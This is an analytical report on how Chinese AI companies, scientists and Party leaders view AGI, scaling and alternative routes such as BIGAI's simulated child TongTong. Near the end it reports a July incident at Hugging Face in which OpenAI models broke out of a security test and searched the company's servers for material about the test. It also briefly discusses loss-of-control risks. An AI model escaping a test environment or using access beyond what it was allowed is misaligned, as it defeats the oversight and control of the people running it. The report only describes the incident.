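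He also described five levels of ability: holding a conversation, reasoning, carrying out whole tasks as an agent, innovating, and running a complex organisation. He thought models were quickly approaching the third level in many fields and were very close to it in coding. He did not say which level would count as AGI, and the choice matters because a system could pass for human in a video call without being able to invent anything.

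Xue expects larger models, more data and more compute to keep producing better AI for the foreseeable future. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had already told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that AGI was bound to be achieved, according to TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025). In July 2026 he promised to take no salary until MiniMax achieves AGI.

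Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has said less about what AGI would be. He has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, which suggests roughly how long he expects to work on it but is not a forecast that he will finish by then.

Tencent's view of AGI is less clear. Dowson Tong, its cloud chief, has played down the idea of a single system that does everything. Yet the company was the largest outside investor in DeepSeek's first funding round, and it hired Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, who represented it at an AGI summit in January 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Tencent may be preparing for AGI, or it may only want good models and a share in a valuable start-up.

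### AI that helps to build AI

In 2026, people at several Chinese labs began to say that their models were helping to develop the next ones. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted at a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest AI trend of the coming year. She said developers could already see a practical way to achieve it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

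Xue went further, saying that all the frontier labs, including MiniMax, were using models heavily to develop the next version, and that coding had passed a "self-recursive" threshold at the end of 2025. He expects the same to happen in office work within one or two years.

Liang was more cautious. He told investors that DeepSeek was now quite certain it needed AI to help it build AGI, and that its next model was meant first to be useful to DeepSeek itself, but that AI was so far doing this work only together with people. Tang has also called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI, while warning of its risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026).

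These claims describe something well short of an intelligence explosion. A programmer who finishes a week's work in a day speeds up AI research, but people still choose the experiments, gather the data and judge the results. The speed-up may shrink if those human steps become the bottleneck. Xue's evidence for a threshold was that coding models had improved faster since the start of 2026. AI doing more of the work could explain this, but labs were also buying more chips and collecting more training data, and he offered no way to tell these causes apart.

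Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers, whom he called the company's most important people, were labelling data. This suggests that DeepSeek's research still depends heavily on people, since he would presumably have given them other work if a model could label the data as well.

Continual learning and recursive self-improvement overlap but are different, though one investor at the meeting treated them as the same thing. Liang wants continual learning because he thinks it would greatly speed up DeepSeek's own research. But a model could learn a customer's habits every day without ever improving the design of its successor. A lab could therefore announce a breakthrough in continual learning without having started the self-improvement loop that would lead to an intelligence explosion.

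### Is AGI a slogan?

Founders who need money and recruits have a reason to talk about AGI whether or not they believe in it, and that reason is stronger now than in early 2024. Zhipu's shares rose twelvefold between its January 2026 listing and Tang's letter in July, and the company plans to spend the proceeds of a further listing in mainland China on AGI, according to Semafor. The Next Web's *MiniMax's CEO won't take a salary until AGI* reported that Yan announced his salary pledge on the day MiniMax set out to raise as much as $2 billion, after its shares had lost about 80 per cent of their value since March.

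A company can say it believes in AGI without acting on it, so it helps to compare its statements with what it has spent or given up, and to ask whether the same choice would make sense for someone who did not expect AGI.

| Company | What it has committed or given up | Why it might do so anyway |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 20 billion yuan of Liang's own money; little effort on consumer products; free release of its models | A larger stake in a company that is rising in value; loyal staff and wide use of its models |
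| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan for AI infrastructure | Growing demand for cloud computing |
| Zhipu | Short-term income from AI applications | Investors who value research progress over early profit |
| MiniMax | Yan's salary and some of his shares | Keeping staff and reassuring investors after a fall in the share price |

Yan's pledge to forgo his salary until AGI is the least convincing evidence here. A founder's wealth is mostly in his shares, so he loses little by working without pay. Yan is giving up more in shares. The Standard's *MiniMax's CEO forgoes salary until AGI as shares dive 16 percent* reports that he will give staff 4 per cent of the company over four years and set aside another 1 per cent for a special fund. But a founder who wanted to keep his engineers would do much the same. If the pledge was also meant to impress the market, it failed, because the shares fell by as much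 as 16 per cent that day.

Tang's promise could cost more, but as worded it still allows Zhipu to sell access to its models. The promise will be easier to judge in 2028, when the two years are over and it is clear which products the company turned down.

DeepSeek has the best record of putting AGI ahead of profit. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, set AGI as the goal when he had no outside investors to please, and he funded the work through High-Flyer for three years. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek earns nothing when companies run its open models on their own machines, and last year it considered closing its consumer products because it was putting so little effort into them. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* cites Liang's argument that a company can release its models openly and still make money.

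Even so, Liang has not had to sacrifice much. His fortune rose from about $16.7 billion to $36 billion after the first funding round, according to Fan and Li. kuber.studio's *DeepSeek's Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog* quotes him as saying that open source and low prices give employees a sense of accomplishment and hold the organisation together, so he also benefits from giving up that income. He told investors that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models.

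DeepSeek's choice of research is weaker evidence of belief in AGI than it first appears. The company discusses continual learning a great deal, which is unusual in China, where people still prefer safer problems that somebody has already shown to be solvable, according to a participant quoted in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. But Liang said that this exploratory work needs very few chips and nobody working on it full-time. Most of DeepSeek's effort seems to go into coding agents and better data, as it would at a lab that only wanted to sell good software. Liang considers coding agents part of the way to AGI, so DeepSeek has reason to work on them whether it is motivated by belief in AGI or by commercial interest.

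Liang probably means what he says, because his early decisions are harder to explain as marketing. Wu and Tang may be just as sincere, but their companies' actions don't show it as clearly. Even if the two men had doubts, Wu's cloud company would probably still build data centres and Tang's listed AI company would still put research ahead of quick profits.

### AGI without superintelligence

Some of these companies may expect AGI but not superintelligence. MiniMax fits this reading best. Xue said that its mission was "not to become a super-intelligent machine or system" but to share the benefits of AI with everyone. He also expects a high single-digit number of leading developers to survive, each with its own strengths, which describes a normal industry. However, a company could choose not to build superintelligence and still expect a rival to do so. A system at MiniMax's fifth level, able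 to run a complex organisation, might also already surpass most people.

This interpretation doesn't fit Alibaba, because Wu named superintelligence as the goal. It fits Zhipu only under its chief executive's modest idea of AGI, not Tang's.

Liang believes that AI can go beyond human knowledge, at least within a certain range, and he has seen no limit to scaling. But much of what he told investors concerned prices, margins and competition. He expects three or four Chinese model companies to end up in real competition and earn only reasonable profits, because the gaps between them are matters of time and cost. ChinaTalk adds that he expects America to keep its lead in capability for now while China supplies cheap AI to the world, and that he does not sound like someone in a hurry.

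Someone who expected an intelligence explosion would find that position alarming, because a follower might never catch up. Liang's calm makes more sense if he expects AI to surpass people gradually and followers to keep up. It could also be wishful thinking, since his company is one of the followers, or an attempt to reassure people whose money he wanted. But it suggests that he disagrees with many American believers in AGI more about how much it matters who reaches it first than about how capable AI will become.

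## The view that general AI needs a different route from scaling

Many of China's senior AI scientists agree with the company founders that general AI is possible and worth building, but they doubt that larger language models alone will produce it. They say these models lack values, an understanding of cause and effect, a body, or the ability to learn from little data. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected their objections, including one from Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), who compared China's progress with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is to reach the moon.

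The critics differ in how much of the existing approach they would keep.

| Scientist | What large models lack | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun, BIGAI | Values, causal and mathematical reasoning | Agents that act on their own values |
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | The structure and mechanisms of the human brain | Networks of "spiking" artificial neurons |
| Xu Bo and Pu Muming, Chinese Academy of Sciences | The variety and organisation of real neurons | Large models plus learning rules from biology and contact with their surroundings |
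| Huang Tiejun, Peking University | Live information from several senses | Large models combined with brain-inspired AI and a body |
| Tang Jie, Tsinghua University and Zhipu | A body in the world | Large models, with ideas taken from the brain |
| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | Efficiency and a true understanding of the physical world | Large models combined with physical laws and structured databases of facts |

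Most of these scientists think language models are not enough for general AI, but they don't consider them a dead end. Zhu and Zeng want to start from something other than large models, while the others would add to them. Huang and Tang both said that scaling would keep working.

### The case against language models

*Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) gives the fullest technical statement of the objection. The title refers to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a brain kept alive in a tank while a computer feeds it a convincing illusion of the world. Putnam argued that such a brain could use words fluently without meaning what we mean by them, because it has never had contact with the things they name. Ma and colleagues think a language model is in the same position, because it has learned only how words follow other words.

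They tried to show this by having two copies of GPT-4 exchange messages, starting with "It is hot today". The copies soon fell into a loop of messages of thanks and wishes for a nice day, and never got out of it. This is weak evidence, because two polite strangers with nothing to discuss would also run out of things to say, even though they know what heat is.

They also cite a more telling experiment, in which another team replaced the words in logic problems with arbitrary symbols but left the logic unchanged, so that "the bear likes the dog" became "e4 likes e5". When GPT-4 had to infer a general rule from examples, its accuracy fell from 52.5 to 9.3 per cent, not far above the 3.6 per cent expected from guessing. When it had to draw conclusions from rules already given, its accuracy fell less, from 79 to 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This suggests that the GPT-4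 of 2023 relied heavily on familiar meanings, but not that it had no grasp of logic.

Ma and colleagues believe that AI needs to act, because an agent can separate causes from coincidences by trying things and seeing them fail. A child can learn what makes a cup fall by pushing it off a table, but a model trained on text learns only what people tend to write about cups. The idea draws on Wang Yangming, a Ming-dynasty philosopher who held that people do not really know something until they act on it.

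Some people in China doubt that a machine must act to understand the physical world. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates a Beijing panel at which Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, discussed OpenAI's video generator, Sora. He said Sora had learned from videos, without being told, that cars usually drive on the right and that a car that fails to turn will hit the hill. He added that people who expected scaling to reach its limits soon were not real practitioners.

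Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, only partly agreed with Zhang. He thought large models were an important route to AGI, but that some aspects of human intelligence might be beyond them. He also pointed out that Sora processes pixels without accurately recognising which are a car and which are the road. The disagreement with Zhu is about whether a model can learn causes by observing enough examples or must itself intervene in the world.

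### Zhu Songchun's programme

Zhu spent 18 years at the University of California, Los Angeles, before he moved to China in 2020 to lead BIGAI. He describes language models as "big data, small task" because they train on trillions of words, but their task is only to predict the next one. He wants "small data, big task", meaning an agent that learns from few examples and applies what it learns to many different tasks.

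Zhu wants such an agent to handle tasks that nobody has listed, so it needs a way to decide what to do next. Ma and colleagues use Lego to explain how it could do this. The agent's world model represents which bricks exist and how they fit together. Its values make it prefer one result, such as a castle, to anything else it could build. The agent compares the castle with what is on the table and gives itself a task, such as finding the next brick. After each step it looks again and sets itself another task.

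They also argue that no number of tasks is enough to make a machine AGI. If a machine that can do a certain number of tasks is not generally intelligent, they say, learning one more will not make it so. By the same reasoning, no number of grains of sand could make a heap. The argument is a good reason not to set an exact threshold, but a machine that can do nearly everything people can may still count as AGI.

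BIGAI is testing these ideas with TongTong, a simulated child. In an interview with the state broadcaster CGTN, published in English as Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu described how its world has grown. TongTong began in a little room with toys on a desktop, where it learned to pick up and move objects and pile them into shapes. The researchers then gave it a larger room to walk and dance in, and later a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine, simulated parents and grandparents, and a younger brother. It then moved to a kindergarten and finally to an "AI Town", where it had to question different people to find out who was responsible for a cat.

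BIGAI released the third version of TongTong on 29 March 2026. *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* (He, 2026), an article in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the town has more than a hundred detailed indoor scenes and a full city outdoors. TongTong can use a search engine, read books and watch videos without being told to. BIGAI puts its mental level at that of a five- or six-year-old.

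To measure progress, Zhu's team designed the Tong test, modelled on developmental tests for infants. It covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, as well as five categories of values, from elementary and advanced "self-value" through two levels of social value to group value. Zhu told Yuan that the test was the world's first testing standard and platform for general AI.

### What BIGAI has shown and what it has claimed

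BIGAI has built a simulated world and an agent, TongTong, that acts in it, and has shown the agent in public. The claims about TongTong's mind are less well supported. BIGAI itself is the source of the claim that TongTong has a mental age of five or six, and it also designed the test meant to measure such things. A five-year-old can also handle many situations that nobody planned for, such as making up a game with a stranger in a park, while a simulated town contains only what its designers put there.

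Wu Yu, a BIGAI engineer, said that TongTong's reasoning is visible at every step, and that this fundamentally avoids the "hallucinations", or confident false statements, of ordinary large models. Visible reasoning would help people find errors but wouldn't prevent them, since an agent can reason openly from a false belief, and one that gathers information from a search engine will pick up some false claims.

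The claim that TongTong learns from small data also needs more support. To check it, outsiders would need to know how much data was used to build TongTong, how many attempts it made in the simulator, and whether a language model generates its replies in conversation. If one does, TongTong's social skills may depend more on big data than the slogan implies.

BIGAI's work on robots is easier to judge, because observers can see whether a robot lands a backflip. On 6 March 2026 the institute presented OmniXtreme, a control system that lets humanoid robots perform dozens of moves, including martial arts kicks, with a single algorithm. Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026) reports high success rates on real machines. The city supports the institute and has reason to advertise its work, but the result is concrete. However, skill in controlling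 a body is little evidence of whether having one makes a machine more intelligent.

### Brain-inspired and cognitive AI

Some critics of scaling look to neuroscience. CSET's 2023 study of Chinese research distinguishes brain-inspired AI, which borrows from neuroscience to improve machines, from cognitive AI, which tries to reproduce human mental abilities whether or not the machine works like a brain. CSET counts language models as cognitive AI, so cognitive AI includes people on both sides of the scaling debate.

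Zeng Yi's laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is building a general AI platform out of spiking neural networks. In an ordinary neural network, each artificial neuron passes a number to the next layer whenever the network runs. A spiking neuron sends out a brief pulse only when the signals reaching it build up past a threshold. The timing of the pulses carries information, as it does in the brain. If most neurons are inactive most of the time, the network could also use much less electricity on chips designed for it. Zeng believes that people can build truly meaningful and beneficial AI only by copying the brain's structure and the mechanisms of natural evolution.

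Xu Bo and Pu Muming propose changing how neural networks learn. The standard method, backpropagation, compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers, adjusting each parameter slightly. This takes a lot of computing. Xu and Pu suggest improving backpropagation or replacing it with rules found in living brains, such as one that changes a connection according to the timing of pulses in the two neurons it joins. Each connection could then adjust without a correction passing back through the whole network.

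Xu has also worked with his colleague Zhang Tielin on "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Their paper, which Hannas and colleagues list, presents a brain-inspired algorithm that reduces this forgetting with little computation. Continual learning, which Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek considers the main thing his own models lack, requires solving the same problem. Liang expects to solve it while improving large models, whereas Xu looks to the brain for a solution.

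These papers address particular weaknesses, and a network that forgets less is still far from being able to write software or explain a contract. CSET's evidence is stronger on the amount of such research than on how well it works. CSET collected 850 papers from 2018 to 2022 by China-affiliated scientists on topics it judged to be steps towards AGI, including memory, reasoning and learning from few examples. Peking University had 153, CAS's Institute of Automation had 152, and BIGAI, which only opened in 2020, had 39.

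CSET says that five Beijing institutions account for 587 papers, or 70 per cent of the total. It added the five institutions' separate counts to get 587, so a paper with authors at both BIGAI and Peking University could be counted twice. The researchers also chose the papers by hand and left out thousands on routine applications. Their collection shows that Chinese scientists work on every topic on CSET's list, but it cannot show what share of Chinese AI research covers those topics.

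CSET concludes that Chinese claims to be working toward AGI are genuine. This conclusion is convincing for scientists such as Zhu and Zeng, who say AGI is their aim. It is less convincing for the other authors, more than 2,000 in all, because people can study robot navigation or image recognition for a whole career without having an opinion about AGI.

### Wuhan

The largest attempt to put Zhu's ideas into practice is in Wuhan, a city of heavy industry and universities. According to CSET's 2025 study of the city, the effort began as two separate projects in the same development zone. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation and Huawei announced a general AI platform with the zone's managers, to bring AI into local industry and science. In November 2022 Peking University opened an institute there, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

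Zhu presented version 1.0 of the simulator in October 2024. It combines data about individuals, groups and public services, and uses many software agents to simulate city life in a three-dimensional model. Chen Shuo, who heads BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, said the virtual society contained millions of people. In principle, an official could test a policy on the simulated city before introducing it and see how residents react, which social scientists can rarely do with a real city. Zhu said the simulator could also be used to monitor population flows.

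The developers hope that using the AI across the city will make it more general. As factories, clinics and offices use it, the AI is exposed to problems and consequences that it could not learn from text. What it learns should improve the services, leading to more use and more experience. Wuhan's AI computing centre was reportedly serving 300 companies by September 2024.

However, the Wuhan project also relies partly on scaling. The Institute of Automation's part is built around Zidong Taichu, a large model for text, images and other media with a claimed 100 billion parameters. CSET calls it "evolvable" because its makers want it to keep developing in open surroundings, but it is still a large model trained in a computing centre. If the Wuhan system became more capable, it would be hard to tell whether the improvement came from Zhu's ideas or the large model.

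### CSET's findings and its warnings

William Hannas and his co-authors, who wrote all three CSET studies, draw stronger conclusions than their evidence supports. In Wuhan they documented the institutes, the computing centres, the simulator and what the developers hope to do, but they reported no measurement showing that AI had become more general through its work in the city.

They warn that Beijing will extend the system to the whole country if it succeeds, and that an AI carrying the Communist Party's values could end up managing social life. They base the first warning on the developers' own ambitions and on China's habit of testing technologies in one city before spreading them. They also write that a 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of research, confirms that the state backs the simulator. In the passage they quote, the foundation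 asks for realistic simulations with many agents but doesn't mention Wuhan or Zhu's project.

The study of Chinese critiques by Hannas and colleagues has a similar gap, because researchers often study a method's flaws in order to keep using it. The study found 78 papers, rejected 15 as off topic and highlighted 24 as examples of work on problems that keep large models from becoming general. One of the 24, on controlling what a language model writes, is by Yang Zhilin and Tang Jie, who now lead Moonshot and Zhipu. Others propose ways to adapt large models with fewer resources or to get better answers from them.

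The same study argues from this evidence that American companies have relied too much on one method, and that China's wider range of research may give it an advantage in reaching general AI. It draws a comparison with solar panels, where early state investment led China to produce at least 75 per cent of the world's supply. But solar panels already worked when China began to make them cheaply, whereas a new kind of general AI would need the sort of original breakthrough that Huang Ping, the Shenzhen scholar who favours diffusion, says China is bad at.

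Funding several approaches also does not show that a country is racing. The Wire China argues that China's strategy follows long-term development goals. A government with such goals might be in no hurry and fund brain-inspired AI to keep its options open.

### Which limits have fallen

Several of the weaknesses that Ma and colleagues described in 2023 have since disappeared. They cited a GPT-4 score of about 12 per cent on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few examples. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, according to GMT8 Press' *Google released a major upgrade model DeepThink* (2026). GPT-4 had ranked in the bottom 5 per cent in programming contests, whereas Deep Think placed among the top eight in the world. Ma and colleagues had also analysed GPT-4's faulty proof of a problem from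 the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores on that year's problems.

The ARC result matters most for Zhu's argument because the puzzles test learning from very little data. A model that solves a puzzle has learned how from the puzzle itself, but only after training on an enormous amount of data. People need far less preparation, so the objection about efficiency still holds in a weaker form.

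Zhu could reply that none of this came from adding parameters alone. Deep Think is a reasoning mode for complex tasks, and such modes use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. He may still be right that expanding existing models cannot achieve general AI, but one of his reasons, that they lack mathematical reasoning, is no longer tenable. Hannas and colleagues made a similar mistake in January 2025, when they wrote that step-by-step reasoning methods had improved models but left them without a core "reasoning engine". Models continued to improve through such methods.

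The critics are right that large models do not keep learning as people do, and Liang admits that continual learning is still unsolved. Agents built on language models can now break a job into steps and carry them out, which is part of what Zhu means by finding one's own tasks, but people still choose the job. Results on puzzles, contests and olympiads are also poor evidence of whether a model understands causes in unfamiliar physical situations.

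Whether these gaps matter depends on the definition of AGI. A model without a body or values could still match people across essentially all cognitive tasks, but Zhu would not count it as AGI because he requires an agent that decides for itself what needs doing. He set out that requirement in 2023, before most of these results, so he did not introduce it in response to them. Still, his definition is no reason to expect large models to stop improving.

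In his CGTN interview, Zhu attacked the people making the rival claim more than their results. He said most people in companies who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and use it as "a term for fundraising". This may be a fair criticism of some founders, but it doesn't explain why the scores went up.

Other evidence supports the critics more. According to Geopolitechs, Tang Jie said at a summit in January 2026 that the returns from scaling were starting to diminish, and proposed judging models by the intelligence gained per unit of resources. *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race*, a Caixin commentary from May 2026, went much further, claiming that leading figures in academia and industry were quietly abandoning scaling. That is not true of DeepSeek or MiniMax, whose leaders both said in 2026 that they expected larger models to keep getting better.

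Reports of a slowdown have later looked wrong before. The Guardian's September profile of Zhu, *‘I have to do it’* (2025), presented him as a man who might hold the key to the AI race. In a passage reposted in *Guardian article on Song-Chun Zhu*, the newspaper supported his doubts by saying that progress had slowed and that GPT-5 had disappointed. Deep Think's scores, which came out five months later, were evidence against a slowdown.

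### A slower arrival or a cheaper one

People who think an essential idea is missing have good reason to expect AGI later, since no one can predict when a discovery will come. Huang Tiejun's forecast of around 2045 fits this reasoning. TongTong's progress also looks slow by BIGAI's own account. The institute opened in 2020 and claimed in 2026 that TongTong had a mental age of five or six. At that pace, TongTong would reach adulthood in the late 2030s. There is little reason to expect a steady pace, though, because researchers can run a simulated child faster than real time and copy it, but they can also get stuck.

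The same view can support a shorter timeline. If the missing idea is a better way of learning, whoever finds it might not need the largest computing centres or the best chips, and AGI could arrive sooner than the growth of computing power would suggest. Zhu told Yuan that an American "narrative" presents data, compute and chips as barriers other countries cannot overcome, and that people who accept it overlook what better algorithms could do. He gave no date, but his actions suggest he thinks time is limited. In 2023 he joined China's top political advisory body and proposed there that the country treat AI with the urgency of a nuclear weapons programme.

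This version of the argument needs careful checking because it is attractive in a country short of advanced chips. Learning from small data can still take a lot of computing power. An agent that learns by trial and error in a simulator needs a computer to work out the consequences of every attempt, and simulating a city of millions of people takes far more computation. Wuhan itself quadrupled the capacity of its AI computing centre between 2021 and 2024, and CSET describes the city's planned total computing power for 2025 as the highest of any city in China.

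## Does China's top leadership expect AGI?

Zhu Songchun proposed treating AI with the urgency of a nuclear weapons programme, a step only the central leadership could order. It is hard to tell whether Xi Jinping and the Politburo share his expectations, because they rarely speak about AI in public and rely heavily on set phrases when they do. They have endorsed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and since 2025 they have spoken more strongly about AI's risks. But the analysts who follow these statements most closely do not cite any in which Xi predicts human-level machines.

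### The Politburo's first use of the term

In April 2023 the Politburo stressed developing 通用人工智能 and building an "innovation ecosystem" around it. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the Skeptic suggests that Politburo members may mostly have been thinking of large language models. The Believer answers that they must have discussed human-level intelligence before using the term, since everyone was talking about AGI at the time.

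The *People's Daily* article that later explained the term supports the Skeptic. It said general AI was still in its "early stages", which suggests the term covered systems that already existed. In 2023 there were chatbots that could translate, summarise and write code, but no human-level AI. The article does not settle what the Politburo expected, because someone who saw chatbots as the first step towards human-level machines could have used the same phrase. But it described systems that can do many tasks, which is a much weaker claim than saying they will outthink people.

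The industry ministry's response was modest too. The projects in its funding round for general AI aimed to build data centres with 1,024 GPUs by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of about 100,000 GPUs. The ministry's staff evidently did not think the Politburo had ordered a crash programme. They may have misjudged what the leaders wanted, though the leaders had two years to correct them.

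### The lecturers and the 2025 study session

Gao Wen went further in a February 2025 article on the passage from weak to strong AI. "Strong AI" usually means a machine with general intelligence like a person's, so Gao thought the move towards AGI had already begun. He also called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition".

Gao's views matter more than most scientists' because he gave the lecture at the Politburo's first study session on AI, in 2018. According to ChinaTalk's account of these sessions, he also co-wrote a 2021 paper on countermeasures to the security risks of AGI. Xi has therefore learned about AI from at least one person who takes AGI seriously. However, the Politburo does not publish the lectures, and Gao spoke four years before ChatGPT was released.

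Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the second session, in April 2025. Party staff choose the lecturer and work with them to fit the talk to the leader's priorities. One professor spent more than three months preparing for a session in 2013, and lecturers can have as many as three dress rehearsals. The choice of lecturer is therefore some evidence of what Xi wanted his colleagues to hear. Helen Toner, in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, called Zheng an "old-school" researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, and took his selection as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in generative AI or AGI.

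Zheng's ambitions for AI are larger than this suggests. Since at least 2016 he has named three challenges for the field: building machines that learn without teachers, understand the world as humans do, and have "self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect". The last goes beyond most definitions of AGI, because a machine could match people at every cognitive task without having emotions. He has also told scientists not to give in to hype. The organisers may have picked him for his work on robots, or because he has long argued for pursuing basic research and applications together, as Xi does.

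Xi's own remarks are better evidence. Xinhua put "strongly oriented toward applications" in its headline, and ChinaTalk notes that similar phrases were far less prominent in the 2018 summary. Xi also said that winning superiority in AI would require breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He called for using 新型举国体制, the state's updated system for concentrating national resources on a goal.

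Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, told DigiChina that under this system the government provides organisation and money but relies on the market for breakthroughs. She concluded that China thinks it can win through adoption and is not racing towards an "elusive" AGI. Her evidence was that after ChatGPT the government had worked on market reform and wider access to data and compute, instead of putting key resources behind chosen AGI companies. Johanna Costigan, then of the Paulson Institute, argued in the same forum that policymakers tacitly supported AGI, provided it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

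Loke and Costigan could both be right, because a government can leave AGI to companies and welcome it if it comes, without expecting it soon. Costigan was mainly answering people who assume the Party would suppress AGI for fear of losing control of it, and nothing Xi said in April 2025 supports that assumption.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society said Chinese leaders increasingly sensed that the United States meant to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. This would explain Xi's concern with chips even if he has no view about AGI himself, since a government may want to defend against a rival's technology while doubting that it will work.

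ChinaTalk concluded that Xi "definitively did not signal any particular emphasis on AGI". It still found the session ambiguous, because his call to plan computing power nationally is also what one would expect before a push for AGI.

### The "epoch-making" technology and the Five-Year Plan

Early in 2026 Xi told ministers and provincial officials that AI was an epoch-making (划时代) change comparable to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to 赵明兰, who writes a personal newsletter. If the account is accurate, this is high praise, but the comparison is typical of the diffusion view, and Huang Ping used two of the same inventions to argue for adoption. None of these inventions could think for its users, so a leader who expected machines to match people at all cognitive work would have reason to choose another comparison. He might still use a familiar one for an audience of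 provincial officials.

On 9 January 2026 *People's Daily* printed a conversation between one of its commentators, Peng Fei, and the brain-inspired AI researcher Zeng Yi, under the headline *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to super AI"). Peng began by saying that people talked enthusiastically about 通用人工智能, and then turned to superintelligence. When paired with superintelligence like this, 通用人工智能 most naturally means AGI. The Party's main newspaper was therefore probably using the term in its stronger sense two months before the legislature passed the Five-Year Plan.

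This makes it more likely that the plan's clause, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, is about AGI. The industry ministry's wording also supports this reading. When the ministry wanted manufacturers to use existing, broadly capable systems, it called them general-purpose large models. The plan could have used the same term if it were only about improving such systems.

Even so, the clause commits the state to very little. The word "explore" suggests that the drafters were not confident that large models would lead to AGI, which fits the state's support for both DeepSeek and Zhu's simulated child. The clause also has no date or target, unlike the State Council's policy on adoption.

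Yang Jianlei gave his reading of the plan in a June 2026 essay in *Red Flag Manuscript*, a sister journal of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. He began with the plan's main passage on AI, which calls for a wider AI+ initiative and a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces. He argued that AI's final role is as a new tool of production, and that the AI people really want is not another kind of mind (心智) independent of humans. He warned that both panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms could lead to strategic misjudgement. He also wanted China to stop depending on what he called the Western "brute-force aesthetics" of piling up computing power and electricity.

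Yang's essay was one of three scholars' contributions that the editors offered for readers' reference, and is not policy. But two articles in *Qiushi* itself that spring had a similar emphasis. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) called AI the core engine of a new scientific and technological revolution. In the other, Yu Xiaohui, president of the state institute CAICT, cited Xi's view that AI is a major driver of that revolution and of industrial change.

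### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. Until then, outsiders had seen only summaries of his fullest remarks on AI, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Near the start he asked: 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？ ("When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?")

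This question is probably the closest Xi has come in public to discussing AGI. It suggests that he sees AI as more than another industrial technology like the steam engine. But it is also a rhetorical opening, and machines might "think" in his sense while remaining far less capable than people. He did not present it as a forecast or give a date.

Xi answered, in the words of Xinhua's commentary on the speech, that AI should be a trusted tool (可信工具) for humanity and remain under human control. This is close to Yang's position, but we can't infer from it how capable Xi expects AI to become, because people already call machines tools even when they outperform humans at chess or protein folding.

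In the speech, Xi used a newer term, 失控 ("loss of control"). Arcesati writes that he had raised this danger in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general, but that Shanghai was his first known mention of it for AI specifically. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* dates an explicit warning to June, so he may have mentioned it earlier. In Shanghai, he also referred to inherent and secondary risks (内生和衍生风险), meaning those that come from flaws in the AI system itself and those that come from how people use it.

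Arcesati thinks these phrases could show a growing worry that AI will behave unpredictably, but she finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders are concerned about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The related word "controllable" (可控) has been common in Chinese AI policy for years and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or independence from foreign technology.

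Writers for *Qiushi*'s website interpreted the speech in different ways. On 19 July the site's commentator praised Xi's image of AI as a fine horse that should run fast and steadily. The dangers the commentator listed were biased algorithms, information bubbles, misuse of data and wider gaps in development, all of which exist already and have little to do with AGI.

Five days later an article under the name Zhong Yan called loss of control a "real" (真实存在) risk. It discussed the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models broke out of a security test and searched the company's servers for material about the test. It also explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips because its only goal is to make them. The article reported that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to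 20 per cent, and that Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, thinks people who fear AI are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

When summarising Elon Musk's views, Zhong used 通用人工智能 for a machine that might escape human control and threaten humanity's existence, so the term can only mean AGI there. By 2026, then, the Party press had used the term for more than general-purpose software, though this does not establish what the Politburo meant by it in 2023.

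Zhong still did not argue that AGI was near. The models that attacked Hugging Face were well short of AGI, so a reader could fully share Zhong's alarm without expecting more advanced AI. Zhong also blamed the incident on America's market-led approach to regulation and wrote that refusing to develop AI was never the right response.

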